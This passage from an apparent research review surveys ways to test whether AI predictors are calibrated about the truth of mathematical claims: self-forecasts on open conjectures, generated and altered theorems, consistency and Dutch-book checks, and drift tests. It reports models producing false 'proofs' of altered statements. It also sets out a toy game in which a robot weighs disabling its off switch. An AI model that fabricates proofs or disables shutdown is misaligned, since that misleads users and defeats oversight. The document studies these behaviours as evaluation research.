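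These five conjectures are included because they were famous and somebody resolved them in the same year, so they don't show that three-fifths of mathematicians' conjectures are false. A list of past successes has the same weakness. *Guess Which Way?* argues that people guess many results correctly before anyone proves them, but its first example is the four color theorem, which is as famous as any of the five. Neither list shows how often experts are right about ordinary conjectures. Even a complete list of resolved conjectures can be misleading if some kinds are resolved more often than others.

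The date of a credence also affects how well it scores. *Watching Over the Zeroes* (2018) describes the Mertens conjecture, which dates from 1885 and would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians once widely believed the Mertens conjecture, but opinion began to turn in the 1940s. By the late 1970s they were convinced that better algorithms would make it possible to refute the conjecture by computation, and Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele did so in 1985. A tester who scores what experts believed "before it was resolved" could therefore report a bad score by using their views from 1900 or a good one by using their views from 1980.

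### A model's forecasts of its own success

For their study of geometric analysis, Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. They wanted half to be relatively unknown and half somewhat known in the field. On 12 August 2026 the model gave each conjecture a probability between 0.50 and 0.99 that it would find a complete proof or a counterexample.

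The model then worked on the problems until 1 September. It could search the literature, run calculations, save files and use several copies of itself in parallel. A separate copy checked each claimed solution, and the team later had the proofs formalized in Lean. The 100 entries ended up as follows:

| Result | Entries |
|---|---|
| Solved by the model while it was making the list | 2 |
| Solved by other people before the forecasts | 6 |
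| Solved by the model after the forecasts | 9 |
| Solved by other people after the forecasts | 3 |
| Faulty question | 5 |
| Still open | 75 |

The main analysis leaves out the eight problems that were already solved and the five faulty questions (two of which, L2 and L30, the model answered as written). For the other 87, the forecasts averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 successes, but there were nine (10.3%).

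| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Expected successes | Actual successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 22.1 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 11.8 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 12.3 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 6.6 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. A constant forecast of 10.3%, the observed rate, would have scored about 0.093. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but even a constant forecast as far off as 30% would have scored 0.131.

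Discrimination was 0.714, so the forecasts seem to contain some information about which problems were easier, but little as measured by the Brier score. Replacing the average forecast in each band with the band's actual success rate lowers that score to about 0.083, only 0.01 better than the constant forecast, and nobody could have known those success rates beforehand.

Even this much discrimination may be due to chance. The original list grouped related problems, such as three about the same kind of surface singularity. The 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, including the five faulty questions, fell into 66 groups. The team repeatedly drew whole groups at random and recalculated the discrimination each time. The 95% interval ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Eight of the nine successes came from the less-known half of the list. The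 only success in the better-known half had a forecast of 0.50, the lowest allowed, so discrimination within that half was 0.167.

The overconfidence is much clearer. The study gives a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ for nine or fewer successes if the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent. The outcomes weren't independent, so that figure is too low. But the successes fell far short of the forecasts in every band with more than one problem, and links between a few problems cannot explain so large a gap.

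### Mistaking a reduction for a proof

The model often seems to have been overconfident because it had found a plausible way to simplify a problem. One example is L32, a conjecture that the critical catenoid in hyperbolic space has an index of exactly four. A catenoid is the shape of a soap film stretched between two rings, and its index is the number of independent ways to deform it that reduce its area. The model assigned a probability of 0.85 to settling the conjecture.

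The model proved that the index is four if two explicit quantities have certain signs, and Lean confirmed this reduction. But the model could not prove that the quantities have those signs, so the conjecture is still open. The model gave a credence of 0.90 to another problem, about the index of a minimal hypersurface, which was the only problem in the top band. It reduced this problem to a family of inequalities that it could not prove uniformly.

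Reducing a conjecture to simpler statements can be progress, but the chance of a full proof still depends on the remaining steps. If a model has a 90% chance of finding a reduction and then a 30% chance of proving the two remaining inequalities, its chance of success is 27%. A forecast of 85% would be reasonable only if the second part were almost certain to succeed. Numerical evidence can also make forecasts too confident. In some of the problems, the calculated quantities had the right sign but shrank toward zero as the parameters approached an extreme case. The proof is hardest in that extreme case, and checking additional ordinary cases doesn't help there.

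The same numerical evidence may still justify a high credence that the conjecture is true. So if a model was overconfident that a conjecture would be proved, that is poor evidence that it would be overconfident about whether the conjecture is true.

### What the study's design leaves open

The model chose the problems and had to give each one a probability of at least 0.50, so the results don't show how well it would have judged problems it considered hopeless. This selection does not by itself explain the overconfidence, because a calibrated model's forecasts of 0.6 come true 60% of the time whether or not it also forecasts problems it rates below 0.5.

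The request for 100 problems may have caused some of the error. If only 20 problems in the field met the 50% condition, the model could have filled the list only by overstating the chances of the other 80. The study may therefore have partly measured whether the model would return fewer problems than requested. Also, because no forecast could be below 50%, each of the 78 failures had a penalty of at least 0.25, so even someone who knew all the outcomes could not have scored below about 0.224.

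The paper also does not specify the number of attempts, copies or tokens per problem. If the model worked longer on problems that it rated highly, it would have solved more of them for that reason alone, and the forecasts would look more informative than they were. A forecast of 0.7 is well defined only for a fixed budget, but the original list assumed several weeks of work, while the paper describes one or two sessions.

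Khaitan and colleagues add that it would take stricter literature searches to rule out that the model had rediscovered known solutions. They tested only one model, in one field.

Even without these issues, the results would be about whether this system resolves a conjecture. The three problems that other people solved after the forecasts therefore count as failures. Counting them as successes would give 12 out of 87, or 13.8%. Neither figure measures how many of the conjectures were true. For L3, a conjectured bound on a certain kind of surface, the model forecast a 0.55 chance of success, and it succeeded by refuting the bound. If 0.55 had been a credence in the conjecture, the outcome would have been scored as 0 instead of 1.

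### A test of credences in truth

A tester who wants to know how well a model judges truth could keep the idea of forecasts on open problems but would have to change most of the procedure. She would draw the conjectures at random from a dated collection, so that the model could not choose them, and allow any probability from 0 to 1. Before anyone tried to solve them, she would ask separately for the probability that

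- the conjecture is true,
- somebody will resolve it by a given date, and
- this system will resolve it with a stated budget.

She could also negate a random half of the conjectures before asking the model about them. About half of the statements in the whole collection would then be true, whatever the share of true conjectures, so a model that tends to agree with any official-sounding conjecture would gain nothing by it.

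Other systems should then attempt every conjecture with the same budget, without seeing the credences, so that a high credence could not lead to extra effort. In the study of geometric analysis, the forecaster was also the solver, so its opinion could affect the outcome. The tester would score each of the three probabilities against its own event. For the first, she would also have to correct for unequal resolution rates.

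Integer sequences would be a cheaper place to start than geometric analysis. Only 12 of the 87 geometric analysis problems had been resolved by the end of the study, and at that rate 300 outcomes would take more than 2,000 problems. At the success rate and spending limit of Adamczewski's experiment with Claude Fable 5, 300 outcomes on integer sequences would take about 680 conjectures and cost at most about $136,000. Mathematicians could give their own credences on a random part of the same list before the provers started, to compare people and models directly on claims that neither had chosen.

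## Generated statements whose truth can be found out

A tester who generates her own statements doesn't have to wait for mathematicians to resolve them. She also has a complete list of them, so famous successes cannot distort the record. But she decides what the statements are like and how many are true, and either choice can make a poor predictor look good.

### Ask now, compute later

The simplest method uses a computation that nobody has run yet. For example, a program can start with a whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat until the result is 1. The tester picks a random 200-digit number and asks the predictor for the probability that it reaches 1 in fewer than 5,000 steps. After recording the predictor's answer, she runs the program on that number to check.

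A predictor can estimate the probability that the claim is true without running the computation. If the number left after each halving is equally likely to be odd or even, the average is about 4,800 steps and the standard deviation about 350, so a good credence is about 0.7. With a limit of 5,500 steps, the claim would be true about 97% of the time. By setting the limit, the tester can choose roughly how many of her statements are true.

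The tester has to stop the predictor from running the program itself. Without code tools, the predictor would have to write out about half a million digits. If she allows tools, she needs a computation that exceeds the predictor's budget. Each answer arrives after a wait, as with the deferral functions of logical induction, but here she sets how long it is. The weakness of such items is that a predictor may need to know only one distribution to be calibrated on all of them.

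### Building theorems forward from axioms

A program can also derive statements from axioms by applying rules of inference. Each result is certainly a theorem, and the tester hides the derivation from the predictor. *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) describes a program that chooses its inferences at random. After the first step, each inference must use the latest result, which makes the proofs deeper. The program cannot produce some kinds of theorem, including claims that something exists. Even so, *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data* (2021) reports that it could produce 77.7% of the theorems in TPTP, a standard library of problems for automated provers.

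*Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem* (Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) replaces the random choices with a prover called E, which derives as many consequences of the axioms as it can within a time limit. A second program selects the more interesting ones, using measures such as how often a result helps to derive other interesting results. To get false items as well as true ones, Quesnel and Sileo add, remove or replace a few of a theorem's premises. Another prover, Vampire, then determines whether the theorem still follows, unless it runs out of time.

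In one of their items, the proposed conclusion is that if a set A is contained in a set B, then A has no element in common with the complement of B (everything outside B). Two of the four premises imply the following, where w is a particular element:

- Either A and the complement of B have nothing in common, or w is not in B.
- If A is contained in B, then either A and the complement of B have nothing in common, or w is in B.

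Since w can't be both in B and not in B, the conclusion follows and the correct answer is "true". The other two premises are distractions.

Quesnel and Sileo tested three sizes of GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, on 3,000 problems of this kind and two related kinds. The largest model's average score fell from 93% on the easiest level to 44% on the hardest. The two smaller models did slightly better on the hardest level than on the one below it, so the levels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

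A theorem derived forward from axioms is true no matter how hard it would be to prove from its statement alone, so its label doesn't depend on the strength of any prover. Such theorems can also be generated in large numbers. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent that discovered tens of thousands of theorems from axioms and inference rules, reusing earlier ones as lemmas.

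### Altering known theorems

A tester can change existing theorems to make them false, instead of building new ones. One 2025 competition problem asked contestants to find every function f from the integers that are at least 10¹⁰⁰ to the integers such that f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y), where c is a fixed positive integer. Only the zero function works. The altered version is the claim that some other function also works.

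For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) gave a language model competition problems with their solutions and had it alter the problems into false statements. A former medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then made the wording more plausible and removed alterations that were meaningless or too easy to spot. When the team asked ten models to prove the 504 false statements, GPT-5 produced supposed proofs for 29% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70%. On the proof problems, GPT-5 produced supposed proofs for 21.5% of the altered statements when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't.

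Petrov and colleagues also tested whether selecting answers by stated confidence could reduce false proofs. They collected 16 answers per problem from each of two Qwen models, along with a numerical confidence for each answer, and kept either the most or the least confident one. The only noticeable improvement came from keeping the larger model's least confident answer, which lowered its rate of false proofs by 6.4 percentage points. High confidence therefore did not indicate that a model had detected the error.

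*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test, BrokenArXiv, with 87 altered claims from the abstracts of recent research papers. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof for 71.7% of them, GPT-5.4 for 37.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 for 4.5%. The labels rely on the original papers being correct.

Every statement in these two tests is false, so a predictor that gave everything a credence of 0 would get a perfect score. A request for a proof also implies that the statement is true, and a model may attempt the proof even if it would give the statement a low probability. For a calibration test, the tester should mix altered statements with true ones and ask for a probability instead of a proof.

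Dropping a condition is easier to automate, but the result may still be true. For example, if n is even and greater than 10, then n² is even. Without "even" the claim is false, since 11² is odd, but without "greater than 10" it is still true. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made about 575,000 statements by dropping conditions from 322,000 theorems in Lean. They first removed conditions that the known proof did not use, but a different proof might not need the remaining conditions either. After training, their models could prove a counterexample for about 54% of a held-out sample within nine attempts. A tester would have to leave the other 46% unlabeled, because some may be true.

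### Conjecture generators and self-play

Other programs propose statements whose truth even the programmer doesn't know. The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers at the Technion in Israel introduced in 2019, looks for formulas that match a mathematical constant to many decimal places. One of its formulas is

e / (e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

Both sides are about 3.78442. A formula this simple whose two sides agree to many more digits is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so a calibrated predictor should give nearly all such formulas a credence close to 1. Mathematicians have since proved this formula, so a tester would need new ones.

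Software can check a generated statement's form much more easily than its truth. The system in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) uses Lean to check that a candidate is well formed and that the library does not already settle it. *SCALAR* (2026), which describes a generator of conjectures about quantum circuits, notes that Lean will rarely prove such conjectures automatically. The tester therefore needs a strong separate prover, which should try to prove both the statement and its negation, as in Adamczewski's experiments.

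In self-play, one system both proposes statements and tries to prove them. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with only the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory. Its language model is untrained at first, so the software restricts it to symbols that keep each statement well formed. In each of five rounds, Minimo proposes 200 conjectures, searches for proofs and trains on what it finds.

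At first, Minimo proved only about 10% to 20% of its conjectures. The others were either false or too hard for it to prove, and a failed search does not show which, so treating them all as false would put wrong labels into the test. Failed searches can still produce true statements. For example, while looking for a proof that 2 + 1 = 0, Minimo may prove that 2 + 1 = 3, and it keeps that result for training.

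Minimo also estimates how likely each position in a search is to lead to a proof. A tester could score those estimates, but they concern whether Minimo will find a proof rather than whether the conjecture is true.

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) use self-play to train a language model that has already learned from other data. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), they train it to propose theorems it can barely prove. These theorems are useful for training, but a test set made from them would consist almost entirely of true statements at the limit of one prover's ability.

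Self-play can also lose variety. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting statements are diverse. In experiments in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the proposing model eventually produced degenerate problems unless another component judged their quality. As in the *clusters* example, thousands of near-copies would add little evidence to a calibration test.

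### Small versions of alignment claims

A tester can also write claims about agents and incentives that have few enough cases for a computer to check them all. The two games below are invented examples.

In a shutdown game, a robot works for ten steps and earns 1 point per step. With probability p, an operator presses the off switch after the third step, and the robot earns nothing more. The robot can disable the switch, but this uses up the first step, so it earns 9 points in total. The claim is that the robot earns more on average by leaving the switch alone. Its average score is then 10(1 − p) + 3p = 10 − 7p points. The claim is therefore true for p = 0.1, where this average is 9.3, and false for p = 0.2, where it is 8.6.

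In a debate game, a judge decides whether a list of seven bits contains more 1s or more 0s. One debater argues for 1s and the other for 0s. Each may reveal up to r bits, and the judge sides with whoever reveals more bits in their own favor. The claim is that the debater who is right always wins. This is false for r = 3, because a list with four 1s and three 0s can end in a tie, but true for r = 4, because the other debater has at most three bits to show. A computer can confirm both answers by checking all 128 lists.

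These versions are so small that a predictor can solve them by simple algebra or counting, in which case its credence should be 0 or 1. To test its judgment, the tester needs games that she can search completely but the predictor can't. A game with four possible actions at each of 12 steps, for example, has about 17 million sequences of actions. She could add more switches, or an operator who reacts to what the robot does, and draw the rules at random. Even a perfect record on such games would not show that they resemble real AI systems.

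### Which tests measured calibration

| Work | Source of the statements | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Quesnel and Sileo | Theorems derived from axioms, with altered premises | Accuracy |
| Petrov and colleagues | Altered competition problems | Rate of false proofs |
| *Beyond Benchmarks* | Altered research claims | Rate of avoiding false proofs |
| Li and colleagues | Theorems with a condition dropped | Counterexamples proved |
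| Poesia and colleagues | Self-play from axioms | Proofs found and their difficulty |

None of these tests measured calibration. Lin and colleagues measured it on generated arithmetic questions, but they tested GPT-3's confidence in its own answers. Khaitan and colleagues measured it on existing open problems, for a model's forecasts of its own success. Testing the calibration of credences in the truth of generated theorems would require little new tooling, since most of the generators already exist.

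### The generator sets the share of true statements

Suppose a predictor finds a promising proof sketch for 70% of true statements and 30% of false ones. If a generator produces 500 true and 500 false statements, the predictor finds a promising sketch for 350 true ones and 150 false ones. The right credence for a statement with a promising sketch is then 350/(350 + 150), or 0.70.

Now suppose that 800 of the 1,000 statements are true, while the sketches and the predictor's skill stay the same. The predictor finds a sketch for 560 true statements and 60 false ones, so the right credence in a statement with a sketch is 560/620, or about 0.90.

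The general rule is simpler in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the evidence is among true statements as among false ones, here 0.7/0.3 = 7/3.

| Share of true statements | Odds before | Odds after | Right credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1/4 | 7/12 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 1 | 7/3 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 4 | 28/3 | 0.90 |

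If a predictor is calibrated on sets in which half the statements are true, 70% of the statements it gives 0.70 are true. In a set where 80% of the statements are true and nothing else has changed, that figure would be about 90%, so an answer of 0.70 would be too cautious by about 0.20. Good calibration on a balanced set may also show only that the predictor has learned what share of the generator's statements are true. Nobody knows that share for open conjectures, so a 0.70 learned from generated statements cannot simply be applied to them.

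The tester can check separately whether the predictor weighs evidence correctly. She mixes true and false statements from the same generator in different proportions, tells the predictor what share of each mixture is true, and sees whether its credences change as the table requires. Every mixture must contain the same kinds of true statements and the same kinds of false ones, because otherwise the likelihood ratio changes too.

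### Clues in the wording

A predictor may recognize an altered statement without understanding it. Many alterations in *BrokenMath* follow one of three patterns: a wrong final answer, a counterexample that doesn't exist, or a property turned into its opposite. Suppose the words "there exists" appear in 40% of altered statements and 10% of true ones. In a balanced set, a predictor that gave every statement with those words a credence of 0.2 would be calibrated on them without doing any mathematics.

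One precaution is to rewrite true and false statements in the same way. For example, negating a theorem always gives a false statement, but the word "not" will reveal that it is false unless the tester also negates false statements to make true ones. She can then use adversarial filtering, which means training a simple classifier on the wording alone and discarding the statements it labels correctly with high confidence. To keep the share of true statements fixed, she should discard statements in pairs, one true and one false.

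The tester must not use the predictor she is testing to filter the statements. If she discarded true statements as too easy because the predictor gave them high probabilities, a well-calibrated predictor would look overconfident, as it does when false claims are resolved faster than true ones.

### Making the statements more like real conjectures

Of the group theory conjectures Minimo had proved by its last round, the one with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element. Multiplying by e changes nothing, so the claim is trivial and no mathematician would propose it, though Minimo's proof took nine steps. If mathematicians' confidence in a conjecture depends on its being natural, as Gowers argues, predicting the truth of random statements like this one is a different skill from judging the conjectures mathematicians propose.

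The tester can make generated statements more like real open conjectures by starting from a dated list of those conjectures and choosing statements with the same field, logical form and approximate length. A program that scores how interesting a theorem is can filter out some of the uninteresting statements, although Quesnel and Sileo don't claim that their scores agree with human judgment. Altered research claims start out more natural because people chose the originals. Experts can also write new conjectures, but their beliefs about whether these are true are not reliable labels, because GPT-5 refuted one of the five conjectures that Feldman and Karbasi wrote for *Gödel Test* (2025).

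Open conjectures have also survived attempts to refute them. The tester can imitate this by first searching for counterexamples and discarding every statement she refutes. This raises the share of true statements, so she has to use the new share when she judges the credences.

Matching works only for features that the tester thinks of, and it does not correct for the fact that statements a prover has settled are easier, on average, than those it could not settle. Theorems built forward can help because their labels don't require a prover to find the proof. The tester can make the derivations deeper and see whether calibration gets worse as the predictor finds fewer proofs. The results for GPT-5 in *BrokenMath* suggest that it might, since false proofs were more than twice as common on problems whose originals the model could not solve.

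Even a varied set from one generator has quirks that a predictor can learn. A random split of that generator's statements would put the same quirks in both the training and test sets, so it is safer to hold out whole generators for testing. For example, if developers train a predictor on altered theorems and theorems built forward, the tester can use delayed computations and finite games.

### A protocol

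1. Choose at least five generators that work in different ways, and keep some of them secret from the predictor's developers. Write down in advance how the results will be analyzed.
2. Generate the statements only after the developers have finished the predictor, so that none can be in its training data.
3. Label each statement by a checked proof, a checked counterexample, a completed computation or an exhaustive search. Report how many statements from each generator remain unlabeled.
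4. Rewrite true and false statements in the same way, filter out clues in the wording, and match the rest to real open conjectures.
5. Make separate sets in which 20%, 50% and 80% of the statements are true. Give the predictor the share in one run and withhold it in another, without letting it remember the first run.
6. Ask for the probability that each statement is true, with a fixed computing budget and no tools that could reveal the answer.
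7. Report calibration, discrimination and the Brier score for each generator and level of difficulty, counting near-copies as one statement. Give the highest credences their own error bound.

Producing the 300 or so independent statements needed to support a 1% error rate for one generator is easy compared with waiting for as many conjectures to be resolved. The number of generators limits the test more than the number of statements does. If a predictor passes on five generators chosen at random from a larger collection, it could still fail on up to 45% of that collection, at 95% confidence. To lower that figure to 5%, the predictor would have to pass on all of 59 randomly chosen generators.

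## Consistency tests on claims that remain open

Generated statements avoid the wait for outcomes by replacing open claims with other claims, while consistency tests use the open claims themselves. Nobody knows whether P equals NP, but a predictor that gives 0.7 to P ≠ NP and 0.4 to P = NP is inconsistent, because its credences add up to 1.1 when they should add up to 1.

### The rules and the price of breaking them

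*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules of this kind. The table applies seven of them to invented credences in three open claims. A is the claim that P ≠ NP. B is the claim that NP ≠ coNP, which implies A. H is the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Problem in geometry.

| Test | Rule | Credences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.7 and 0.4 |
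| Consequence | P(B) ≤ P(A) | 0.8 for B, 0.7 for A |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(H) − 1 ≤ P(A and H) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(H) | 0.9 for A, 0.8 for H, 0.6 for both |
| Disjunction | the larger of P(A) and P(H) ≤ P(A or H) ≤ P(A) + P(H) | 0.9 for A, 0.8 for H, 0.85 for at least one |
| Sum | P(A) + P(H) = P(A and H) + P(A or H) | 0.6 for A, 0.5 for H, 0.4 for both, 0.8 for at least one |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(H given A) = P(A and H) | 0.8 for A, 0.5 for H given A, 0.6 for both |
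| Rewording | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.8 in English, 0.65 in French |

The credences in the "sum" row obey the conjunction and disjunction rules, so a predictor can pass several tests and still be inconsistent.

A bookie can make a certain profit from any of these violations. If the predictor in the second row will buy or sell $1 tickets at its own credences, the bookie can buy a ticket on A for 70 cents and sell one on B for 80 cents, which puts him 10 cents ahead.

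| Truth | He receives for A | He pays for B | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| A true, B false | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| A and B both false | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The fourth combination is impossible because B implies A. The bookie needs no opinion about whether P equals NP, and if nobody ever resolves the question, he keeps the 10 cents.

He does need to know that B implies A. As in Hacking's proposal, a predictor is at fault only if it ignores an implication it knows, so testers should use obvious implications or put the proof in the question.

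An inconsistent predictor can also improve its Brier score without learning anything about the problem. Suppose it lowers its probability for P ≠ NP from 0.7 to 0.65 and its probability for P = NP from 0.4 to 0.35. Its total squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.245 if P ≠ NP, and from 0.85 to 0.845 if P = NP. The improvement is only 0.005 whichever is true, so if P = NP, almost all of the error remains.

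### How well consistency tracked accuracy

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed consistency tests for AI systems whose answers people cannot check. They found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 broke even the negation rule on one-sentence forecasting questions, according to Paleka and colleagues.

The 2024 study asked whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. It tested forecasters built on eight language models, with questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended. To compare violations of different rules, the team calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee against a standard kind of automated market. For a credence p in a claim and q in its negation, the profit is

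−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The measure is zero when p + q = 1. For credences of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.010, the value the team used as the threshold for failure. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.057. Both sums differ from 1 by 0.1, but the measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where safety decisions need the most precision.

The next table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive figure means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

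| Test | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Disjunction | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation exists because better models are better at both tasks. The error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten rules. The conditional test's correlations were much higher, possibly because the test is harder to pass without thinking. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation and rewording tests but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

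Models that reasoned well could also be inconsistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation tests on the first set of questions and 56% of the rewording tests.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) replaced separate rules with one calculation. For any set of related credences, a computer finds the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. This profit is also the smallest limit on changes to each credence that still allows the whole set to be made consistent. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two non-overlapping ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two credences add up to only 0.7833, so a trader who splits a dollar equally among three bets, one at each credence, gains 1.1 cents whatever happens.

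They tested 15 models on 100 pairs of a stock and a date, with 14 related events for each pair. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy scores.

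Adding irrelevant remarks to the question could increase the profit about tenfold for GPT-OSS-120B, and even a note that the asker's phone battery was at 70% increased it significantly. Averaging repeated answers helped little, since 95% of the answers were identical across all five runs. But when the model received all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Testers should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, because a predictor that has just answered 0.7 can subtract to get 0.3 for the negation.

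Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, for which no outcomes exist yet, and found average profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. The same calculation would work for open conjectures.

A test result can also depend on how testers extract probabilities from the model. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) derives them from next-token predictions and compares ways of adjusting them. On a test of consistency across mutually exclusive statements about location, Gemma-3-12B scored 18.5 with one adjustment and 59.4 with another. Scores for negation were poor for every adjustment and model family.

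### Stress tests for the Scientist AI predictor

Bengio and colleagues need their predictor to understand statements as people intend them, and they concede that their argument for this is informal. In Remark 4.12 they recommend testing it in any system that someone actually builds. The tests use pairs of statements that differ in one respect:

- A paraphrase or translation should get the same credence as the original.
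- Statements that contradict or entail each other should get credences that respect the relation.
- A statement of fact should get a different treatment from a report that someone asserted it.
- The predictor should handle factual wording even for kinds of statement that its training data mostly present as people's assertions.

The third test compares a predictor's credence in a conjecture with its credence that a mathematician wrote that the conjecture is true. A predictor could reasonably give 0.99 to "a complexity theorist wrote that P ≠ NP" and 0.8 to "P ≠ NP". None of the rules above constrains this pair, because neither statement implies the other. But if the two credences rose and fell together across hundreds of conjectures, the predictor might be estimating what mathematicians say instead of what is true.

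The fourth test matters most for open mathematics. Every question about whether a conjecture is true uses factual wording, even though LawZero's training data present conjectures mainly as claims people have made.

The remark also suggests checking whether the statements that the Explainer proposes concern facts about the world as well as what people have said. These are all proposals for a future system, so there are no results yet.

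### Credences that drift

The tests so far compare credences held at one time. A credence will also change as the predictor thinks longer, but the predictor should not expect it to rise or fall on average. If it expects its credence to average 0.8 after another hour of thought, it has reason to move to 0.8 now. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value equals its present value.

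Suppose a predictor is about to read an attempted proof of a conjecture. It expects a 30% chance that reading the attempt will raise its credence in the conjecture to 0.95, and a 70% chance that its credence will drop to 0.5. Its credence now should be 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.635. For the test to work, the tester has to choose attempts at random. If she shows only the promising ones without saying so, she can predict that the predictor's credence will tend to rise, although the predictor cannot.

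He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested language models for one kind of drift, in which reasoning reinforces whatever the model thought at first. They fitted a straight line,

change in credence = M × first credence + constant,

and used the slope M as the score. If M is 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains 0.04 more at each step of reasoning than one that starts at 0.4. The credences came from a second model, which read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported the claim.

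The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject when the models reasoned step by step. Instructions to think critically barely reduced the average slope, from 0.075 to 0.072. On forecasting questions, setups with larger slopes also had worse Brier scores. When models predicted which papers a conference would accept, He and colleagues found no such relation, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. They did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, which is how developers now train the strongest models.

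If every credence rises by 0.05, the slope M is zero and only the constant shows the drift. For open conjectures, a tester could record credences after a minute and again after an hour, then compare the averages separately for claims that started near 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If claims that started at 0.6 average 0.75 after an hour, the first credences may have been too cautious, or the extra reasoning may have made the predictor overconfident, and the drift alone doesn't show which. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's own successive answers, which also requires no outcomes.

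### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

ARC has tried to work out what this principle requires in mathematics. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the informal arguments mathematicians use when they have no proof. One example uses the random model of the primes, which treats a number near N as prime with probability about 1/ln N. With no information about how the primality of x relates to that of x + 2, one can presume they are independent and multiply the probabilities, which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. This estimate grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many pairs. Adjusting for small divisors raises the estimate by about 30%.

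ARC wants a program that does this systematically, which it calls a heuristic estimator. The estimator would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess that further arguments could change, whereas a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof.

The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, with probability 1. In fact 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability of 1 allows for chance but not for an overlooked connection, and Christiano and colleagues say that their estimates need not be calibrated. A calibrated credence must also include the chance that somebody has overlooked such a connection. This adjustment would often be needed, since they estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this type for over 75% of the unsolved problems in number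 theory on Wikipedia.

They list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, it should respect proofs, and irrelevant arguments should not affect it. They knew of no estimator with all six. They left out the requirement that every valid argument improve the estimate, because no estimator could meet it. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof increases the error from 1 to 2.

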